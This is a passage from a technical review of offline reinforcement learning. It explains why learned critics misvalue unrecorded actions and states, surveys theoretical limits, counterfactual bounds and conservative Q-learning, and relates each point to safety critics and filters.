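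Kumar and colleagues consider BCQ too strict, because it keeps the policy close to the frequencies in the data. Their method, BEAR, only requires actions to be reasonably likely under the data. If an operator lifts the cup high 95% of the time and low 5% of the time, a BEAR policy is allowed to lift it low every time. On data from half-trained policies, BEAR clearly beat BCQ, which often did little better than copying the data. BEAR's performance still declined in some long training runs.

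In the same experiments, an ordinary algorithm with neither constraint often did well on data from a random policy, where every action has a fair chance of appearing, but failed on near-optimal data. Skilled behaviour can therefore be worse training data for a critic than random behaviour. A safety critic trained on a careful operator's log has the same problem, because the log contains few of the actions the critic most needs to reject. Varied data do not guarantee reliable values either, since DDPG's values were unstable even with the heavily disturbed final buffer.

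### Wrong choices without inflated values

In these robot tasks, the critic's value estimates often became absurd, which made the failure easy to notice. Such obvious errors were not typical when Ostrovski and colleagues repeated the concurrent experiment on 57 Atari games, with an active agent that played and a passive agent that learned from the same batches of data in the same order. The passive agent generally failed to learn adequately, but strong and growing overestimation appeared in only about 12 games. The two agents' critics tended to agree on the actions that the active agent usually took, but their top-ranked actions differed in more than 75% of states.

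Ostrovski and colleagues then tested how much of this was due to bootstrapping. In four games, they trained the passive critic on targets from the active agent's critic, so both networks received the same sequence of targets. The overestimation disappeared, but the passive agent still failed in all but the easiest games. In another test, the passive agent began as a copy of a trained agent and learned from data that the original went on producing. Its performance collapsed, even when the passive critic learned to predict the recorded returns without bootstrapping. That critic's predictions fitted the recorded behaviour well, but its values for rare actions were badly wrong.

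These results qualify Kumar and colleagues' account without refuting it. Bootstrapping can greatly amplify errors, but a network can misjudge rare actions even without bootstrapping. The results also undermine the obvious safeguard of checking a critic on held-out portions of the log. That check tests the state-action pairs on which the passive critics did well, so a developer could approve a critic that ranks untried actions almost arbitrarily.

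Several variations of the experiment suggest that missing actions are the main factor in the gap between the active and passive agents. The gap narrowed when the active agent took more random actions. It did not change substantially when the game itself sometimes repeated the previous action instead of the chosen one. Extra training on the same data made the passive agent worse. The gap shrank substantially when 10–20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, and disappeared when half did.

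### The highest values lie at the edge of the action range

*Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (Yue, Lu and colleagues, 2023) found that as Q-values diverge, the critic's highest-valued actions move to the limits of what the motors allow. The paper traces the divergence to a feedback loop called self-excitation. An update that raises the prediction for a recorded state-action pair also changes the network's predictions for other pairs, including unrecorded ones. In a simple network with two inputs, raising the prediction at (0.1, 0.2) raised the prediction at the distant point (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much.

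Suppose that raising the prediction for a recorded action by 1 also raises the prediction for the next action in its training target by 4.5. With γ = 0.9, the target rises by 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05. The recorded action's prediction is now further below its target, so the next update is larger. If the next action's prediction rose by only 0.5, the target would rise by 0.45 and the gap would narrow. Yue and colleagues turned this comparison into a measure that indicates whether training will diverge. In one run, they used steps 450 to 500 to predict that the network would collapse at step 605, and it did. Their analysis leaves out the slowly updated copy of the critic that most practical algorithms use to compute targets.

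One remedy is layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each layer of the network to a standard mean and spread. Each update then has more effect near the training point than far from it. With only 1% of the usual data, adding layer normalisation to one popular offline method raised the total score across nine locomotion tasks from 70 to 228.

Stable values can still favour the wrong actions. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) tested this on standard simulated datasets. The critics learned only from the next actions recorded in the data, so their training never used the value of an unseen action. A policy then searched for the action with the highest Q-value in each state. The numbers below give the average action size, where 1 means every motor is at its limit.

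| Dataset | Recorded actions | Highest-valued actions, no layer normalisation | Highest-valued actions, with layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, half-trained policy | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Robot hand with a pen, imitated demonstrations | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Four-legged robot, small maze | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Four-legged robot, very large maze | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Layer normalisation made almost no difference. The likely reason is that ReLU networks extrapolate linearly, so they continue any upward trend past the edge of the data. A filter that falls back on the highest-scoring action could therefore respond to danger with an extreme, untried command.

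The table shows where the critics' highest values lie but not how wrong those values are, since full power is sometimes the best action. The paper also includes a toy problem with known values, in which the correct value is the distance from the centre of a square and the data cover only a disc of radius 0.5. Without layer normalisation, predictions outside the disc became very high. Layer normalisation lowered them, but they were still above those inside. High predictions outside the disc are not necessarily wrong, because the correct value also rises there, from 0.5 at the disc's edge to 1.41 in the square's corners. The paper applies a cautious standard, under which predictions outside the disc should stay below the best value inside because the data contain no information about what happens outside.

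The proposed method, PARS, combines layer normalisation with much larger rewards, which make the network distinguish more sharply between recorded and distant actions. It also trains the critic to give the lowest possible value to physically impossible actions, typically 100 to 1,000 times beyond the motors' limits, so that values fall as actions get closer to that range. In the maze tasks, PARS scored 81.6 on average, against 60.6 for the best earlier methods in the comparison.

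The method works best when Q-values are positive, because the larger rewards leave predictions for distant actions comparatively close to zero. Zero is a pessimistic value for a critic of task reward, but it means perfectly safe for a critic that predicts the probability of failure. The same tendency would therefore make untried actions look harmless to a safety critic, so the method would have to be changed to push their predictions toward failure instead.

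Extrapolation error can also appear while an agent is still collecting data. In *For SALE*, Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues (2023) gave critics a much larger input that depended on the action. The value estimates for a simulated four-legged robot showed sudden jumps, and the robot's performance dropped at the same moments. New experience eventually corrected the errors. In the meantime, limiting the targets to the range of values that the critic gave to recorded state-action pairs kept training stable.

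### The finding in 2026

*SMAC* (2026) still treats errors in value estimates as the central difficulty for offline methods. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) reduces these errors by shifting the actions in the training targets towards nearby ones that have a high value and on which two critics agree.

Recent work questions whether a learner should avoid all unseen actions. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) separates them into beneficial and detrimental ones, and reports that the beneficial ones have clearly higher Q-values across 10,000 states from the data. Those Q-values are the critic's own predictions, so the comparison cannot show that they are accurate. Improvements in the final policy's score are better evidence for limited extrapolation. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites one method that achieves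 such an improvement, DMG, which mixes recorded actions with mildly unfamiliar ones in its targets and so reduces overestimation without giving up generalisation.

Unfamiliar states have received less attention than unseen actions. The experiments with Hopper, HalfCheetah and the D4RL datasets all train on recorded states and vary the action. Yue and colleagues' test with 1% of the data also made unfamiliar states more common, but it measured scores and divergence, not the accuracy of values in those states. SCAS, a method which the same 2026 review describes, suppresses unseen actions and uses a learned model of the dynamics to steer the agent back towards familiar states. The critic therefore evaluates unfamiliar states less often, but a latent safety filter or a shutdown payment may depend on the values of those states.

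## What theory says the data can settle about an unvisited state

The fixed-dataset experiments don't show whether a better algorithm could have learned the right values from the same data. In some cases no algorithm could, because two different environments would produce the same data but give an action different values, and the data can't determine which value is right. Theorists have identified several such cases, along with extra assumptions that would resolve them.

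### How one wrong entry spreads through a table

The easiest case to analyse is a table with one entry per state and action, because no network approximates the values. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that Q-learning on a fixed dataset converges to values that are correct for a modified world. In that world, a recorded action leads to each next state as often as it did in the log, while an unrecorded action ends the attempt at once with a reward equal to its table entry before training. An unrecorded action is therefore worth 0 if the programmer filled the table with zeros, or 12 if the programmer filled it with twelves. Since every action in an unvisited state is unrecorded, the data determine nothing about the value a table gives that state.

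Bootstrapping also spreads these arbitrary values to recorded actions, and the resulting error can be calculated. Let p(s′) be the true probability of each next state after an action and p̂(s′) its frequency in the log. Let Q be the true value under the policy and Q̂ the value learned from the log. Each satisfies its own Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = sum over s′ of p(s′) · [ r + γQ(s′, a′) ]

Q̂(s, a) = sum over s′ of p̂(s′) · [ r + γQ̂(s′, a′) ]

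Define the error as E = Q − Q̂, so that an overestimate has a negative error. Replacing Q(s′, a′) in the upper equation with Q̂(s′, a′) + E(s′, a′) and subtracting the lower equation gives

E(s, a) = sum of [ p(s′) − p̂(s′) ] · [ r + γQ̂(s′, a′) ] + γ · sum of p(s′) · E(s′, a′)

The first term is the mismatch between true and recorded probabilities, weighted by the learned value of each outcome. The second term is the average error one step later, multiplied by the discount factor.

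The nudge that breaks a vase one time in five is an example of this mismatch. Suppose an intact vase is worth 0.8 after discounting, a broken one is worth −5, and all three logged nudges left the vase intact. The true value of the nudge is −0.36, but the table gives 0.8. The error is (0.8 − 1) × 0.8 + (0.2 − 0) × (−5) = −1.16.

To see how an error is inherited, suppose the arm passes through positions A, B, C and D in that order. At D the policy takes an action that nobody recorded. Its true value is 2 and its table entry is still 12, so the error is −10. The moves from A to B, B to C and C to D are all in the log and always have the same result, so there is no mismatch at these positions. With γ = 0.9, the errors are:

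- at C, 0.9 × (−10) = −9
- at B, 0.9 × (−9) = −8.1
- at A, 0.9 × (−8.1) = −7.29

The table overvalues the move from A by 7.29, even though the log describes that move perfectly. If the move from C reached D only one time in five, and otherwise led to a state whose value was correct, the overestimate at A would be about 1.46.

Discounting offers less protection to some safety critics. The equation for the probability of failure has no discount factor, so if the critic underestimates the risk at D by 0.5, it also underestimates the risk at A by 0.5. In the undiscounted equation behind latent safety filters, an overestimate can also pass to earlier states in full, unless an earlier state's margin is low enough to cap it.

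Fujimoto and colleagues also prove that the error is zero for all possible rewards only if the recorded frequencies equal the true probabilities for every state and action that the policy encounters. If an action in a given state always has the same result, one record of each such pair is enough, and a policy that keeps to recorded actions gets exactly correct values. BCQ uses neural networks to approximate this restriction to recorded actions. If outcomes vary by chance, exact values may require unlimited data. In both cases, the guarantee does not help a filter that has to value a proposed action outside the log.

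### Why good coverage and a suitable network are not enough

A network can do better than a table because its predictions for different states depend on the same weights. Theorists usually model this by giving the learner a list of candidate value functions and asking how many records it needs to choose among them. For a learner to count as efficient, that number can grow with the length of the task and, slowly, with the number of candidates, but not with the number of states, which is enormous for camera images.

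Two conditions seem enough to make this possible. *Realisability* means that the correct value function is among the candidates. *Concentrability* means that the data cover everything any policy could reach, with a number C setting how strong the coverage must be. If some policy has an 8% probability of being in a given state and taking a given action at some step, that pair must make up at least 8%/C of the data, which is 0.5% for C = 16. A reachable pair that is missing from the data violates the condition for every C. The condition therefore requires much better coverage than most critics in safety mechanisms have.

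Even so, the two conditions do not suffice. Chen and Jiang conjectured this in 2019, and Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, proved it. Their construction amounts to a choice between two paths. The left path leads to a known, steady payment. The right path leads at random to one of a large number of rooms, which will be called live rooms here. A live room leads either to X, which pays 1 at every step from then on, or to Y, which pays nothing. There are also decoy rooms, which lead to Z or Y, and which no action can reach. The learner does not know which rooms are live, and it has to choose between two possible kinds of world:

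| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rooms that are live | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a live room leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that a decoy room leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Payment per step at Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Recorded rooms that lead to X, Y and Z | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 |
| Better path | Left | Right |

The left path is worth as much as a 3/8 chance of X, so the right path is worse in world A and better in world B. The data sample all the rooms evenly, both live and decoy, and the totals are the same in both worlds. The payment at Z would distinguish the two worlds, but the log does not contain it, and concentrability does not require it because no policy can reach Z. The records help distinguish the worlds only when the same room appears more than once, for instance once as the room the right path led to and again with its outcome, and such repeats are rare when there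 are enough rooms.

Foster and colleagues prove that the number of records any algorithm needs grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. This holds even with only two candidate functions, two actions and C = 16. An agent acting in the environment could instead take the right path a few dozen times and count how often it reached X.

The difficulty arises because the data include states that are irrelevant to any policy, which the paper calls over-coverage. If the log covered only live rooms, the share leading to X would give the answer immediately. More varied data can therefore make a value harder to learn, even though variety mostly helped in experiments.

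A real log comes from a policy that reached the states in it, which rules out unreachable rooms. Foster and colleagues therefore prove a version for data that real policies could have collected. This version stacks many layers of rooms, so that the agent can reach Z but almost never does. The number of records must then grow either as a power of the number of states or exponentially in C or in the effective length of the task. The main result also extends from finding a good policy to estimating the value of a given one, which is a critic's job.

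Given these worst-case results, a developer cannot establish a critic's accuracy just by pointing to broad coverage and a network flexible enough to represent the true values. The results do not imply that a particular robot's critic is wrong.

Several stronger assumptions restore the guarantee:

- *Completeness.* Applying the Bellman equation to any candidate function must give another function on the list. This is stricter than realisability, and adding a single function can break it, so a more flexible network does not automatically come closer to satisfying it. In the example with the rooms, a complete list would need exponentially many functions.
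- *Stronger coverage.* The data must cover every state that could follow any state and action, including unreachable ones. The log would then have to include Z.
- *Known visit frequencies.* The learner also gets a list of functions that can represent how often policies visit each state. Without prior knowledge, this list may have to be impractically large.
- *Deterministic outcomes.* If each action in a given state always has the same result, concentrability and realisability are enough.

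Foster and colleagues left open whether recording whole trajectories instead of separate steps would help. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (2024) proves that whole trajectories help if concentrability holds and every policy's value is a weighted sum of known features. The paper also describes a negative result, that the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task if only the evaluated policy's value has this form.

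Some results need less coverage but assume more about the candidates. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data* (2024) describes one that needs the data to cover only a single policy, provided the learner can also represent the ratio between that policy's visits and the data. But the exact combination of assumptions matters. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) constructs hard problems in which the data cover only part of what policies can reach, even though the candidates satisfy both realisability and completeness. It also extends these problems to whole trajectories.

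### What would happen and what would have happened

All of these results concern the consequences of taking an action from now on. Some mechanisms depend instead on what would have happened in an episode that is already over. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) places the two questions on different levels of the Pearl hierarchy. It gives the example of whether braking hard will avoid an accident for the first question, and whether hard braking prevented one for the second.

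A driver deciding whether to brake needs an *interventional* value, which averages over everything that might happen next. To judge afterwards what a different choice would have led to, the driver needs a *counterfactual* value, which also uses the known outcome as evidence about the conditions in that episode, such as how slippery the road was. The value functions V and Q are interventional by definition.

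Perfect knowledge of the interventional value can leave the counterfactual one completely open. Suppose that cars in a certain state crash half of the time if they drive on and half of the time if they brake, and that unlimited data have made both figures exact. One car drove on and crashed. Two different worlds fit the figures:

- In half of the episodes there is ice on the road, and the car crashes whatever it does. In the other half it is safe either way. Braking would not have prevented the crash.
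- In half of the episodes there is an obstacle ahead, and only braking avoids it. In the other half another car follows closely, and only driving on avoids a collision. Braking would have prevented the crash.

The probability that the car would still have crashed is 1 in the icy world and 0 in the other. Mixtures of the two worlds give every probability in between. More episodes would not narrow this range, because each one shows the result of only one action. A more detailed state description would help, because including the ice and the following car in the log would distinguish these situations. If the state determined the outcome of every action, the interventional and counterfactual values would be the same.

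Failure critics, latent safety filters and AUP need interventional values. So does the compensation for shutdown, even though it concerns a state that may never occur. The harm constraint of Vaskov and colleagues needs counterfactual values, because it compares the learner with a default policy under the same chance events. If the learner drives on, the default policy brakes, and a crash counts as a violation of 1, the average harm is 0 in the icy world and 0.5 in the other. Vaskov and colleagues can distinguish the two worlds because they replay the simulator's random events. A world model trained only on recorded transitions could match all the crash rates and still get the harm wrong.

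Sometimes a log does not even determine the interventional value. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Bo and Zhang, 2026) describes a windy corridor beside a pool of lava. An expert who can feel the wind walks forward when it is favourable and waits when it is not. The learner sees the expert's moves but not the wind. In the log, walking forward never leads into the lava, so the critic overvalues it, and more demonstrations of the same kind would reinforce this error.

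The log does provide a range for the chance that an action is safe. Suppose the wind is favourable 60% of the time. The log then shows that walking forward is safe in those cases but contains no evidence about the other 40%, so the overall chance that walking forward is safe is between 0.6 and 1. A critic trained in the ordinary way would estimate that chance as 1. Huang and colleagues prove that using the worst case consistent with the log gives a lower bound on the true probability of reaching the goal. Their method, which approximates this worst case with learned models, had substantially higher success rates than standard training.

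The same bias can affect the compensation for shutdown if people press the button after noticing something missing from the critic's inputs. The critic would then probably overestimate the value of continuing to run in the cases where people intervened.

### Interval bounds and what they cost

When the data fit many causal models, one option is to compute the range of answers across all of them. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, derive formulas for such ranges. For the car, let p be the chance of a crash when driving on and q the chance when braking. Given that the car drove on and crashed, the probability that it would also have crashed if it had braked lies between

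max { 0, (p + q − 1)/p } and min { 1, q/p }

With p = q = 0.5, the range is the full 0 to 1. If braking leads to a crash only 10% of the time, the range narrows to between 0 and 0.2, so the data support the claim that braking would probably have helped. If both chances are 0.9, the range is 0.89 to 1. Bounds are therefore most useful when outcomes are nearly certain or the actions differ greatly.

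In practice, the transition probabilities are estimates, so *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) replaces each one with a confidence interval. It then calculates the lowest and highest counterfactual value of a policy across all the transition probabilities in the intervals and all the causal models that satisfy certain assumptions. If the intervals contain the true transition probabilities with 90% confidence, the resulting counterfactual model also has at least 90% confidence.

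The test of the method used a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal and avoid a hazard. In one version the agent moves in its chosen direction 90% of the time, and in a noisier version only 40%. The table gives average bounds over 100 observed paths, with the width in brackets.

| Basis for the transition probabilities | 90% grid, true average 333 | 40% grid, true average −40 |
|---|---|---|
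| 10,000 paths | 183 to 398 (215) | −284 to 144 (428) |
| 100,000 paths | 228 to 392 (164) | −232 to 125 (357) |
| 1,000,000 paths | 241 to 389 (148) | −221 to 119 (340) |
| Exact probabilities | 249 to 387 (138) | −192 to 102 (294) |

The bounds contain the true average every time, but most of their width remains however much data the learner has. Even exact transition probabilities leave a range of 138 in the calmer grid and 294 in the noisier one. In the noisier grid, the range does not establish whether the alternative policy's return would have been positive or negative. The test checks the bounds only for averages over many episodes, not for any single episode, because it relies on the fact that the average counterfactual value must equal the interventional one.

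These widths depend on two assumptions about the causal model. *Counterfactual stability* means the outcome would have been different only if the other action makes some different outcome relatively more likely. *Counterfactual monotonicity* means that seeing an outcome never makes it less likely under the other action, and never makes an outcome that could have occurred but did not more likely. Both assumptions can be wrong, even though they sound reasonable. In the car example with p = q = 0.5, stability implies that braking would certainly not have prevented the crash. This excludes the world with the obstacle and the following car, which is an ordinary traffic situation and fits the data equally well.

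Transition data cannot test these assumptions, because the models they rule out predict the same transitions as the models they allow. On the test problems, dropping the assumptions had little effect on average. The average width of the range for a single transition probability rose from 0.55 to 0.65 in the 40% grid and hardly changed in a simulation of sepsis treatment. The effect on individual transitions can be much larger. In one of Lally and colleagues' examples, the known transition probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. The counterfactual probabilities are exactly 0.4 and 0.6 with the assumptions, but can be anywhere from 0 to 1 without them.

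Much earlier work avoids ranges by choosing a single causal model, usually Gumbel-max. In the same example, Gumbel-max gives exact values of 0.35 and 0.65, but these are only one of many possible answers. Policies based on the interval method had better worst-case values than Gumbel-max policies in all the test problems. This is partly because the interval method optimises the worst case, but it also shows how much can depend on an arbitrary choice of model.

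None of this transfers directly to the critics in latent safety filters. The formulas apply only when the list of states is finite, the possible transitions are known, and no hidden factor influenced the recorded actions. Lally and colleagues leave hidden factors and continuous states to future work. An action with no records would also have extremely wide confidence intervals.

### Whether shared structure solves the problem

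Real critics are networks rather than lookup tables, and networks pick up regularities in the world. For example, a vase at the left edge of a table behaves much like one in the middle. Yao and colleagues report near-accurate values for actions close to recorded ones, which supports this view. Structure can determine a value where there are no data, but only if the designer assumes the right kind of structure.

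Suppose the true value is a weighted sum of known features, such as the cup's height and its distance from the tray. If the learner could observe the values of a few suitably different states, it could work out the weights and calculate the value of every other state. But a bootstrapping critic observes rewards and next states instead of values, and these may not be enough to determine the weights.

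A world with two states shows why. Being beside the vase always leads to being next to the tray, with a reward of 0, and the log contains only this move. The designer knows, correctly, that the value is 0.9w beside the vase and w next to the tray, for some unknown weight w. With γ = 0.9, the Bellman equation for the recorded move is

0.9w = 0 + 0.9 × w

This is true for every w. The assumed structure links the two values, but the Bellman equation already implies that link. More records of the same move would not determine w, however many there were. Foster and colleagues cite a proof by Amortila and colleagues that data covering every feature can leave even the best policy undetermined in a two-state world.

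In larger problems, the data may determine the weights in principle, but only with an impractical number of samples. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline reinforcement learning, gives a lower bound on the number of samples that grows as (d/2)^H, where d is the number of features and H the number of steps. For 20 features and 10 steps, that is 10 billion samples, ignoring constants. *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that exponential bounds of this kind hold even if every policy's value is linear in the features and the data cover all the features. It treats these results as a reason to assume completeness.

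Designers can also assume smoothness, so that values change by at most L per centimetre. If a recorded position has a value of 0.9 and L is 0.1, a position one centimetre away must have a value between 0.8 and 1. But if moving one centimetre can break the vase and change the value from 0.9 to −5, L must be at least 5.9. The value one centimetre away could then be anywhere from −5 to 6.8, a range too wide to be useful. Smoothness therefore helps least near the boundary between safe and unsafe states, where it matters most for a safety critic. Huang and colleagues need a similar assumption for continuous actions, because an expert almost never takes the exact action being evaluated. They assume that outcomes change gradually with the state, the action being evaluated and the action the expert chose.

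A developer can check such assumptions only in part. Two recorded positions with very different values can show that L is too small, but no set of records can rule out a steeper drop between or beyond them. To check completeness, a developer can test whether the network fits its updated targets on recorded states and actions, but the assumption also covers states and actions outside the log, where there are no targets to fit. Low error on held-out records has the same limitation, as the passive Atari agents showed.

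If a real state is safe to visit, a designer can test the critic there by measuring the returns that follow, which also adds to the evidence for nearby states. A designer can't measure what an untaken action would have returned in a finished episode, except in a simulator that can replay the same chance events. A designer who can't test a value may have to settle for an estimate that errs in a known direction, which conservative Q-learning aims to provide.

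## Conservative Q-learning and what its lower bound covers

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) trains a critic so that its errors tend to be underestimates. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the method's influence to this recasting of offline learning as conservative value estimation. CQL's proofs cover only states in the dataset, and for the version that most people use, they bound only the critic's average value over the policy's actions, so they do not guarantee that a CQL critic never overestimates.

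### The penalty, term by term

An ordinary offline critic minimises the squared gap between its prediction for a recorded action and the bootstrapped target. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* adds a penalty:

Loss = α · (A − B) + ½ · average of [ Q(s, a) − target ]²

- A is the average Q-value, over the states in the dataset, of actions from a chosen distribution, for now the policy in training.
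- B is the average Q-value of the recorded actions in the same states.
- α sets the strength of the penalty.

Term A lowers the Q-values of actions that the policy favours, and B raises those of recorded actions. The squared term limits both effects, but only for recorded actions, since only they have targets. A therefore mostly affects actions without data. Levine and colleagues describe the recorded actions as "anchored". A simpler version of CQL leaves out B.

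In a table of values, one can solve for the result. Let π(a) be how often the policy takes an action in some state and β(a) how often the data contain it there. The action counts towards A in proportion to π(a) and towards the squared term in proportion to β(a), so the loss is smallest at

without B: Q = target − α · π(a)/β(a)

with B: Q = target − α · [ π(a)/β(a) − 1 ]

Suppose an operator lifted the cup high 90% of the time and low 10% of the time, while the new policy does each half of the time. With α = 0.1, the Q-values differ from their targets by these amounts:

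| | High lift | Low lift | Average over the policy's actions | Average over recorded actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without B | −0.056 | −0.5 | −0.278 | −0.1 |
| With B | +0.044 | −0.4 | −0.178 | 0 |

Adding B makes the policy's average less pessimistic, but it also puts the high lift above its target.

Most of the paper's experiments use a variant that replaces A with a soft maximum, the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over all actions. For Q-values of 1, 1 and 9, the soft maximum is 9.0007, so nearly all of the downward push goes to the action valued at 9. A robot's motor commands are continuous, so the algorithm cannot sum over all of them and instead estimates the soft maximum from ten random actions and ten sampled from the policy.

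### Two theorems and their conditions

The first theorem concerns the version without B. With high probability, for every state in the dataset and every action,

Q̂(s, a) ≤ Q(s, a) − α · (discounted sum of π/β) + (discounted sum of sampling errors)

Here Q̂ is the learned value and Q is the true one, and both sums run over the steps the policy would take from that point. The sampling error for a state-action pair is inversely proportional to the square root of its number of records, so a hundred times as much data cuts the error to a tenth. If α is large enough for the deduction to outweigh the sampling errors everywhere, Q̂ is at most Q for every state-action pair.

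The second theorem covers the version with B:

V̂(s) ≤ V(s) − α · (discounted sum of D) + (discounted sum of sampling errors)

V̂(s) is the average of Q̂ over the policy's actions, and D is the sum over actions of (π − β)²/β. D is zero if the policy's action probabilities match those in the data and positive otherwise. In the example it is 1.78, which gives the deduction of 0.178 in the table. If every later state had the same deduction and γ were 0.9, the policy's value would be 1.78 too low.

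This theorem does not bound individual Q-values, as the CQL paper stresses. If the high lift ends the attempt and earns 1, its target is exactly 1, so its Q-value of 1.044 is an overestimate. The Q-value of an action earlier in the task may still fall below its true value, because its target includes an underestimate of the next state's value. The paper uses the weaker bound because training a policy only requires a bound on the average over that policy's actions, but a filter that checks one proposed action at a time needs a bound on each action's Q-value.

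Both theorems depend on several conditions:

- *States in the dataset.* Because offline training never queries the critic on other states, the paper applies the penalty only at recorded ones, even though the finished policy may leave them. No term of the loss touches any other state, and the theorems make no promise about one.
- *Supported actions.* The penalised distribution may include only actions that the data-collecting policy also took in that state. The derivation goes further and assumes that every action has some records there. If β(a) is 0, nothing opposes the downward push, and a table entry would fall without limit. For continuous motor commands almost every exact action lacks a record, so the bound depends on how the network generalises.
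- *A large enough α.* The required size depends on how variable the rewards and transitions are, which a developer rarely knows.
- *Slow policy changes.* During training the policy keeps moving, and the bound survives only if it moves slowly compared with the critic. The paper therefore gives the policy a learning rate of about a tenth of the critic's.

The paper extends the second theorem to critics that are linear in known features, and to neural networks when their training is approximated as linear. In these cases the bound holds for the average over the dataset's states rather than for each state. The paper leaves a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

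### Predicted values against actual returns

The paper tested the second theorem on real networks by comparing the average value each critic predicted for its own policy with the discounted return the policy achieved. The table gives the prediction minus the return, so a negative number is an underestimate. The ensembles use the lowest prediction among several critics, and BEAR is the earlier method that restricts the policy to reasonably likely actions.

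| Hopper dataset | CQL | CQL without B | Lowest of 2 critics | Lowest of 20 critics | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-trained and expert policies | −43 | −151 | 3.7 million | 24,000 | 66 |
| Mixture of policies | −11 | −23 | 15 million | 2,500 | 1,399 |
| Half-trained policy | −7 | −157 | 26 trillion | 885,000 | 4 |

Only the two CQL versions gave predictions below the actual return on all three datasets. Adding B brought the predictions much closer to the return, as the theory implies. Adding critics to the ensemble did not consistently help. On the half-trained data, the lowest estimate from 4 critics was too high by about 440 million, and the lowest from 10 was too high by about a trillion.

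These results are good evidence that CQL prevents runaway overestimation. But all three datasets come from one simulated robot, and each figure is an average over recorded states. A critic could therefore pass this check and still overvalue particular actions, or every state outside the data.

The result also depends on tuning. In the robot experiments, α rises automatically while the difference between the soft maximum and B exceeds a budget τ, and otherwise falls towards zero. With τ = 2, α sometimes grew into the millions and Q-values fell to around minus one million. With τ = 10, the penalty did not prevent overestimation on several datasets of human demonstrations, and Q-values rose above one million. A budget of 5 gave lower bounds on those datasets. The developers chose these settings by looking at predicted Q-values for recorded actions, without running the policy. This check can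 reveal a Q-value of a million, but it would not reveal a safety score that is too high by 2.

### Excessive pessimism

A valid lower bound can still be useless, since predicting minus one million for every action would satisfy both theorems. Levine and colleagues described the version without B as too conservative, and its policies were often worse. On the half-trained Hopper data, its average return was 1,028, compared with 1,866 for the version with B.

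Even with B, the deduction depends on how far the policy's choices differ from the data, not on how much data there is. In the lifting example, the low lift loses 0.4 whether the log contains a hundred low lifts or a million. A developer with more data can choose a smaller α, but the same α applies to both well-covered and poorly covered states. *Pessimistic value iteration*, which *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, instead subtracts a small amount for frequently recorded pairs and a large amount for rare ones. The CQL paper sketches a modified version of its penalty that would also vanish with unlimited data.

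*Exclusively Penalized Q-learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yeom, Jo and colleagues, 2024) measured the unnecessary part of the deduction on a simulated pendulum. The data at the starting state covered all motor torques evenly, while the policy chose torques close to zero. The policy's actions were therefore well represented in the data, so there was little extrapolation error to correct. CQL still gave these actions a substantial negative bias and the other actions a positive one, and both biases grew with α. From the second state on, the policy matched the data, so no later deductions hid the positive bias. These results closely match the table formula and confirm that CQL can overvalue an action the policy seldom takes.

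Pessimism lowers performance most when the data are mostly poor, because a good policy then has to differ most from them. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, mixed random and expert data for two simulated robots and found that CQL's scores fell as the random share rose from 50% to 90%. Because the total size of the dataset stayed the same, the expert data also shrank to a fifth, so the result does not isolate the effect of pessimism. Their remedy lets the policy differ from the data by a set amount without any deduction. Within that amount, no deduction offsets sampling errors, so the lower bound has no margin for them.

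Several other variants try to penalise less, or only where it matters:

- Yeom and colleagues scale the penalty down in states where the policy's actions are frequent enough in the data. They prove that the policy's average value is still a lower bound if α is large enough.
- Shimizu, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Strategically Conservative Q-Learning*, penalise only actions that lie far from recorded ones, and leave nearby actions to the network's ability to interpolate. A second network learns to reproduce recorded actions, and an action counts as far away if this network reproduces it badly.
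- *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) constructs moderate training targets for unsupported actions instead of simply pushing their values down.
- *ACL-QL* (2024) adapts the level of conservatism during training.

*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) keeps CQL's penalty but changes the targets. Each target follows the recorded trajectory for up to five steps, instead of using a single recorded step followed by the critic's own prediction. The critic then depends less on its predictions for the new policy's actions, and a small α is enough. Across 15 simulated locomotion datasets, this method averaged 83 points, against 67 for CQL and 79 for the mildly conservative method. Milder pessimism did not help in the two largest mazes, where the mildly conservative method scored 2.5 and 7.5, against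 16 and 15 for CQL.

These scores measure how well the policies performed, and a better policy does not imply a more accurate critic. Also, Kim and Oh's critic estimates the value of an agent that mixes the new policy with the one that collected the data, so their bound does not directly apply if a developer deploys the new policy alone. If a careful operator collected the data, the mixed agent could be much safer than the deployed one.

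Kim and Oh also continued training with new experience after the offline phase. Agents that started from CQL critics performed worse at first, and the drop was greater for larger α. A conservative critic can therefore be a poor starting point for further learning even when it works well for choosing actions from a log.

### What follows for safety mechanisms

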